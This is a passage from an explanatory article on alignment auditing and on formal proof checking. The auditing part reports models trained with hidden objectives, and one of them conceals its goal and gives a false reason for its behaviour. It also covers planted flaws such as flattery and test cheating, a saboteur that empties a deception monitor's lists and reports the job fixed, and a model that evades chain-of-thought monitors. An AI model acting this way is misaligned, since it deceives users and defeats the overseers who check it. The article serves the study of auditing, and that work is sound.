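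The second stage taught the model to exploit the biases it had read about. The researchers showed it pairs of answers and trained it towards the one that exploited more of them. They kept five biases out of this stage, but the finished model exploited those more often too, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

In the third stage, the researchers had Claude invent ways to get the model to reveal its objective, and trained the model to prefer replies that kept it hidden. Concealing the objective was part of pursuing it, because one of the biases in the documents was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

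One of their examples shows the effect. The model had explained photosynthesis and given a plant's efficiency as 3.5%, "or roughly 1:28 odds", and a user asked why it had added the odds. Before the third stage, it attributed them to a bias in the reward models used in its training. Afterwards, it said that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities, which a user who wasn't already suspicious would probably accept.

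Building the original model took 8 to 12 person-months of full-time work, according to an estimate in the comments on Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). He thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months. The teams are also a limited resource, because they can't play again once they know the answer.

### Three places to look

The auditor can start by talking to the model, which requires no special access. Asking it directly about its objective is unlikely to work after the third stage of training, but that stage mostly covered the replies it gives as an assistant. An auditor who controls the model's raw input text can have it write the user's next message, or continue a document that begins by saying an assistant's strange behavior has a particular root cause.

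In the original game's model, 1.2% of samples from the first trick revealed information about the biases, compared with 11.4% from the second. To have a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first trick and 25 with the second. This takes little computing, but a person or program has to recognise the revealing sample.

Both tricks almost entirely failed on the rebuilt model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each one 100 times. A trick that works 1.2% of the time would fail on every attempt about 30% of the time, so the first trick's failure could be bad luck, but the second's couldn't plausibly be. Two models with the same objective and very similar training can apparently differ a lot in how easily they reveal it.

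An auditor can also search the training data. A semantic search finds passages by meaning, so a query about odd preferences in reward models can find a relevant document that uses none of the same words. Fabien Roger, commenting on Marks's post, wrote that this kind of search "obviously helps a ton" with this model. It should help here because the training data contained documents that described the flaw in plain English. Real training data may not include such documents, and a company that buys access to a model normally can't search its training data.

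The third place is the network's internal activity, which requires the weights. For each token it processes, a large model produces thousands of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few features, each of which a person might be able to name. In a standard version, training minimises

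‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x is the activity, dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets how much that matters.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (4, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder could use the first two directions at strength 4 each, or the third alone at strength 4. Both reconstruct the activity exactly, but the second has half the total strength, so training favours it. A researcher then reads passages in which that feature is active and tries to say what they have in common.

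The expert's time goes into this naming, which can easily go wrong. In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or told people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward-model biases, a link an auditor would want to find. Before the model's special training, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who relied on the old description might have passed over it. The researchers knew the objective when they found the feature, and they say they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

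### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game as often as researchers like, because they start each run without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time.

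The agent tended to settle on an early idea and stick with it, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Running more agents should produce some gain by chance alone. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick the right answer from up to ten.

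Interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agents' successes. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the 42% may be too high for a new model.

Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations with each test model and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It did so by producing many possibly worrying records for a person to read. The agent reduced the work of searching, but much of the inspection work shifted to reading those records.

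### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Tests on one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours to plant. One model, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. For each behaviour they made four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

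The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
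|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Control of the first words of each answer, with prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| Any one of the last three, with the auditor writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
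| Internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't inspect the model's internals, so the auditor doesn't need its weights. The auditor does need to control the raw input, which a chat window doesn't allow. Part of these tools' advantage is that each call tries 20 or 100 prompts at once.

Tools that use internal activity helped with only some models. In models where Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. After the stronger training, which also penalised examples of confessing, an auditor with these tools scored between three and four points lower than one with only chat.

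Some tools did much better on particular models than they did on average. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when somebody mentioned a specific law. With chat alone, the auditor found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor found it in 8, because active features about AI governance prompted questions about policy. With a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, the auditor found it in 14. But two of the tools that only vary the prompts led to 15.

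The auditor found the flattery of Anthropic's researchers in a different way. None of the internal tools helped, but when the auditor made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training.

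Roger had predicted something like this in his comment on Marks's post, where he expected that a given method would often work on a given model either nearly every time or hardly ever. If he is right, an average of 58% is a poor guide to choosing a tool, and an auditor should try several very different ones.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent deciding how to use them. Some tools that produced good evidence in those tests did little to help the auditor, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

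The auditor never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts. Summaries of test conversations sometimes distracted the auditor, which asked the model about a third as many questions of its own when it had them. With the summaries, it noticed more often that one model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often that another withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

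The auditor also sometimes misinterpreted useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder highlighted a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The summaries for another model plainly described it becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

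A better model might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. For now, the gap is a reason to distrust a demonstration in which a researcher who knows the answer shows that a tool reveals it, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know what it points to.

### Two hours with five models

A human auditor can do well with help from an automated agent. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 records. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

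He had two hours for 2,100 records, or under four seconds each, so he read the ones the agent had scored as most concerning. In one, somebody had asked a saboteur model to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception and kept crashing. The model edited the program so that its lists of suspicious phrases came back empty, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged nearly all the incriminating records individually, but its overall report on the other two models omitted those records, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. An average can easily hide a few high scores. If 20 records in 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.09.

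The result is an encouraging sign that a couple of hours of expert time can be valuable, but this was an easy version of the problem. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and Treutlein and colleagues say it would be much harder to catch work that was only slightly worse than it should be, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. An auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks, which the researchers' automated agents weren't yet good at.

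### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor can read this chain of thought without any knowledge of neural networks. It can expose an intention that the action conceals. In the saboteur audit, an employee falsely claimed emergency authority and ordered a model to release another AI system without permission. The model correctly refused, but it had written in its reasoning that its real goal was sabotage, and that refusing might earn it more freedom later if the request was a test.

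Software can do much of the reading. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced automated monitoring of all the model's tool use for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant, so automated reading is cheap only compared with paying for an expert's time.

The larger problem is that the text may leave out what matters. An employee's notes on how she chose a supplier can be accurate in every detail and still not mention that the supplier is her cousin. A model's written reasoning influences its answer, because the model reads that text as it continues, but a lot of the network's computation never appears in words. Training can make the omission worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

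OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes could. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and says that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

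Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, which few customers would do. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes Astra's system card (the technical report published with a model) as saying that monitorability also fell in the company's standard tests. The card defines monitorability by how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour that did occur, so Astra's better behaviour wouldn't explain the fall.

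In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's Astra model uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

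OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. That is sensible, but AuditBench's results for methods that inspect the network's internals are not very encouraging.

### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Nearly all these success rates come from flaws that researchers planted, and a natural flaw might be easier or harder to find. It could be easier because nobody has trained the model to hide it. For example, the web assistant that guessed a ticket price might have revealed the guess if somebody had asked.

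There are better reasons to think that natural flaws are harder to find. A short burst of training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of the network's activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a flaw that develops over the whole of training may be spread much more widely. Ryan Greenblatt, in another comment on Marks's post, added that today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them is unusually effective. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most, so researchers could spend years improving tools on test models that don't resemble those systems.

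Marks agreed that good test models are hard to build. *AuditBench* addresses this by varying how researchers plant the flaw and requiring a tool to work on many kinds of model before researchers trust it. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

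I don't think any single success rate from these studies applies to a real model. AuditBench still covers only two ways of planting a flaw, mostly in one base model.

 They can rule out confidence in a tool more easily than they can justify it.

Natural flaws have the opposite drawback. Anthropic's agents also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, but without a complete list of that model's flaws, nobody can count the ones they missed.

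Researchers can still use natural behaviour to test whether a tool explains what it finds. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, then edited the prompts to see what caused them. If a model recommends a cheaper hotel to a user who mentions a child, a researcher can remove the mention and see whether the recommendation changes. Agents with tools for reading internal activity predicted the results of such edits no better than agents that had only read the transcript. These models weren't necessarily concealing anything, so the transcript may already have contained most of the useful information.

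## Mathematics written by AI and checked by a proof program

A reader can judge a mathematical proof without knowing anything about its author. If every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, even if a model with a concealed objective wrote the proof. But checking the steps is hard. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and one attempt that the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

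A formal proof removes most of this reading. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into steps so basic that a small program called the kernel can check each one. The reader has to trust the kernel, but not the model that wrote the proof.

Here is a short statement in Lean:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)`

The theorem is that if a and b are even whole numbers, their sum is even. The proof writes a as r + r and b as s + s, then rearranges the total as (r + s) + (r + s). The kernel confirms that every step follows Lean's rules. The proof covers all even whole numbers, while a unit test would try only particular ones.

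In Lean, an author can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry" in place of a step, so a reader should search for that word. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that it did not appear in the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read just the formal statements. A mathematician then needs to understand only the technical terms in each statement, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains.

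### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half the results were published without full verification. Formal proofs may be much rarer in some fields. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in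 number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

One of the formal proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page manuscript shows that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues report that someone else has repeated the Lean check.

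OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing the proof in some and correcting the statement in others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that counts only problems found within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher.

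More errors could spread in the same way. One manuscript claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote about the manuscript. If a Lean proof assumed those two results, the kernel would confirm only that the manuscript's result follows from them.

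Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but also expects some serious errors among those without formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Nobody seems to have published how many manuscripts outside experts have read in full and accepted.

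### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone could write it in Lean's notation like this:

`∀ n > 2, Even n → ∃ p q, (Prime p ∧ Prime q) ∧ p + q = n`

In words, for every even n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that both are prime and they add up to n. Now suppose that the person types an arrow instead of the second "and" sign:

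`∀ n > 2, Even n → ∃ p q, (Prime p ∧ Prime q) → p + q = n`

This means that there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. The proof is now trivial, because p and q can both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, the claim holds for every n. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the proof has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

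A reader could miss the wrong symbol, especially next to a long and impressive manuscript, but she could find the fault quickly by testing a number for which the claim should fail. For example, 11 isn't the sum of two primes, yet the same choice of 4 and 4 "proves" the faulty claim for 11 too.

An added assumption can have a similar effect. If the statement covers only even numbers below a million, a computer can prove it by trying them all. Definitions also need checking, because some of Lean's differ from what most people expect. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that subtracts a larger number from a smaller one may not mean what its author intended.

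Leech and colleagues report that four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta result should be fairly easy to confirm, since its statement is short and uses a familiar definition. A result that needs hundreds of lines of new definitions would take much longer.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion, and released a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the paper's proof and the Lean proof don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem can still be true, but the Lean check doesn't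 verify the argument in the paper, which is the one people are trying to learn from.

### Whether the result matters

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is new or important. OpenAI's August results had formal proofs, but mathematicians still argued about credit. Scientific American reported that one of them, Fournier-Facio, complained that the company's announcement left out two recent papers in which people had made progress on one of the problems.

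The 372 published problems are about 9% of those OpenAI gave the model, and this selection makes their importance harder to judge. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, other mathematicians can't tell whether the model did well on questions they cared about or mostly on questions nobody had tried very hard to answer.

### Formalising and refereeing

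Formalisation used to take experts so long that few mathematicians bothered, but AI has made it much faster. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The formal check added about a fifth to the time. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By November it could do the same in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports. These figures are elapsed times, and running more agents at once can shorten them without saving any money.

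Comparable figures for refereeing are hard to find, but refereeing can take years. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, in which every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version of his proof had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification appeared in November 2026.

Refereeing also misses errors. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 mistakes in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, when it formalised a huge theorem about finite groups. Automatic formalisation isn't always reliable either. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the work turned out to be full of errors.

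Suppose a referee needs 40 hours to check one main result from the October release and one hour to check a formal statement. The 156 formalised results would take her about four weeks, and the other 216 would take more than four years. Both times are guesses, but formalisation would still save time unless the formal statements were extremely hard to read. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have let people start with the results that needed the least checking.

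Experts still have to do all the checking when a proof is not public. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists tried to verify it.

### Using Lean on an agent's plan

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It checks a workflow, a written plan that divides a task into steps and specifies what information each step receives. A language model reads the instructions for each step and writes what must be true before the step starts and what should be true when it ends. Lean then checks that the earlier steps provide everything the later ones need.

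In one coding workflow, for example, the step that verified a fix needed evidence from the step that made it. But the workflow ran each step in isolation, so the evidence could not reach the verification step. Lean detected this before the agent started.

The Lean check assumes that the agent can complete any step whose starting conditions hold. A plan that includes the step "find the cause of the bug" can therefore pass even if the agent then fails to find it.

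Wang and colleagues tested whether the check was useful by using five models to compare workflows that passed it with workflows that failed it, three of each on each of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average success, workflows that passed | Average success, workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI research papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

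Agents did better with the workflows that passed, but still failed 42% of the coding problems and 63% of the questions. With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The repairs are better evidence. When the researchers let information pass between the steps of a failing coding workflow, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

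Lean also did better than an AI reviewer at judging the coding plans. GPT-5.5 gave the three failing plans a higher average score than the three that passed, apparently because it overlooked what information was available to each step. On the plans for answering questions about papers, its judgments mostly matched Lean's.

### Conditions that a language model wrote

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formal part begins only once the conditions have been written, just as a proof checker starts from a statement that somebody has already formalised. They used language models to write the conditions because writing them by hand would be impractical. They then checked all 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows and found 36 mistakes (2.5%).

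That is an average of three wrong conditions per workflow. Of the 36, 34 were too permissive, which is the more dangerous error because it can let a faulty plan pass. Correcting them didn't change the verdict on any of the 12 workflows. This is reassuring, but with so few workflows, the result would be compatible with wrong conditions changing the verdict on up to about 22% of workflows, even if these 12 were a random sample.

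Another 158 conditions were too vague for a program to check, such as whether there was enough evidence that a fix was complete. A language model has to judge these from the record after the agent has run.

The other conditions can be exact and still depend on facts that Lean cannot check. In the aquarium task, Lean could confirm that the agent had correctly subtracted the price of the annual passes from the price of the day tickets. But the child's ticket price would be an assumption in the proof, and the proof would be equally valid if the agent had guessed that price.

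Formal proof is more promising for verifying limits on what an agent can do. A developer could write a payment program that blocks spending above $500 unless a person approves it, then prove that no request can bypass the limit. The limit would hold whatever the model wrote, as long as the agent had no other way to pay. But the proof wouldn't show that a $400 payment had bought the right tickets.
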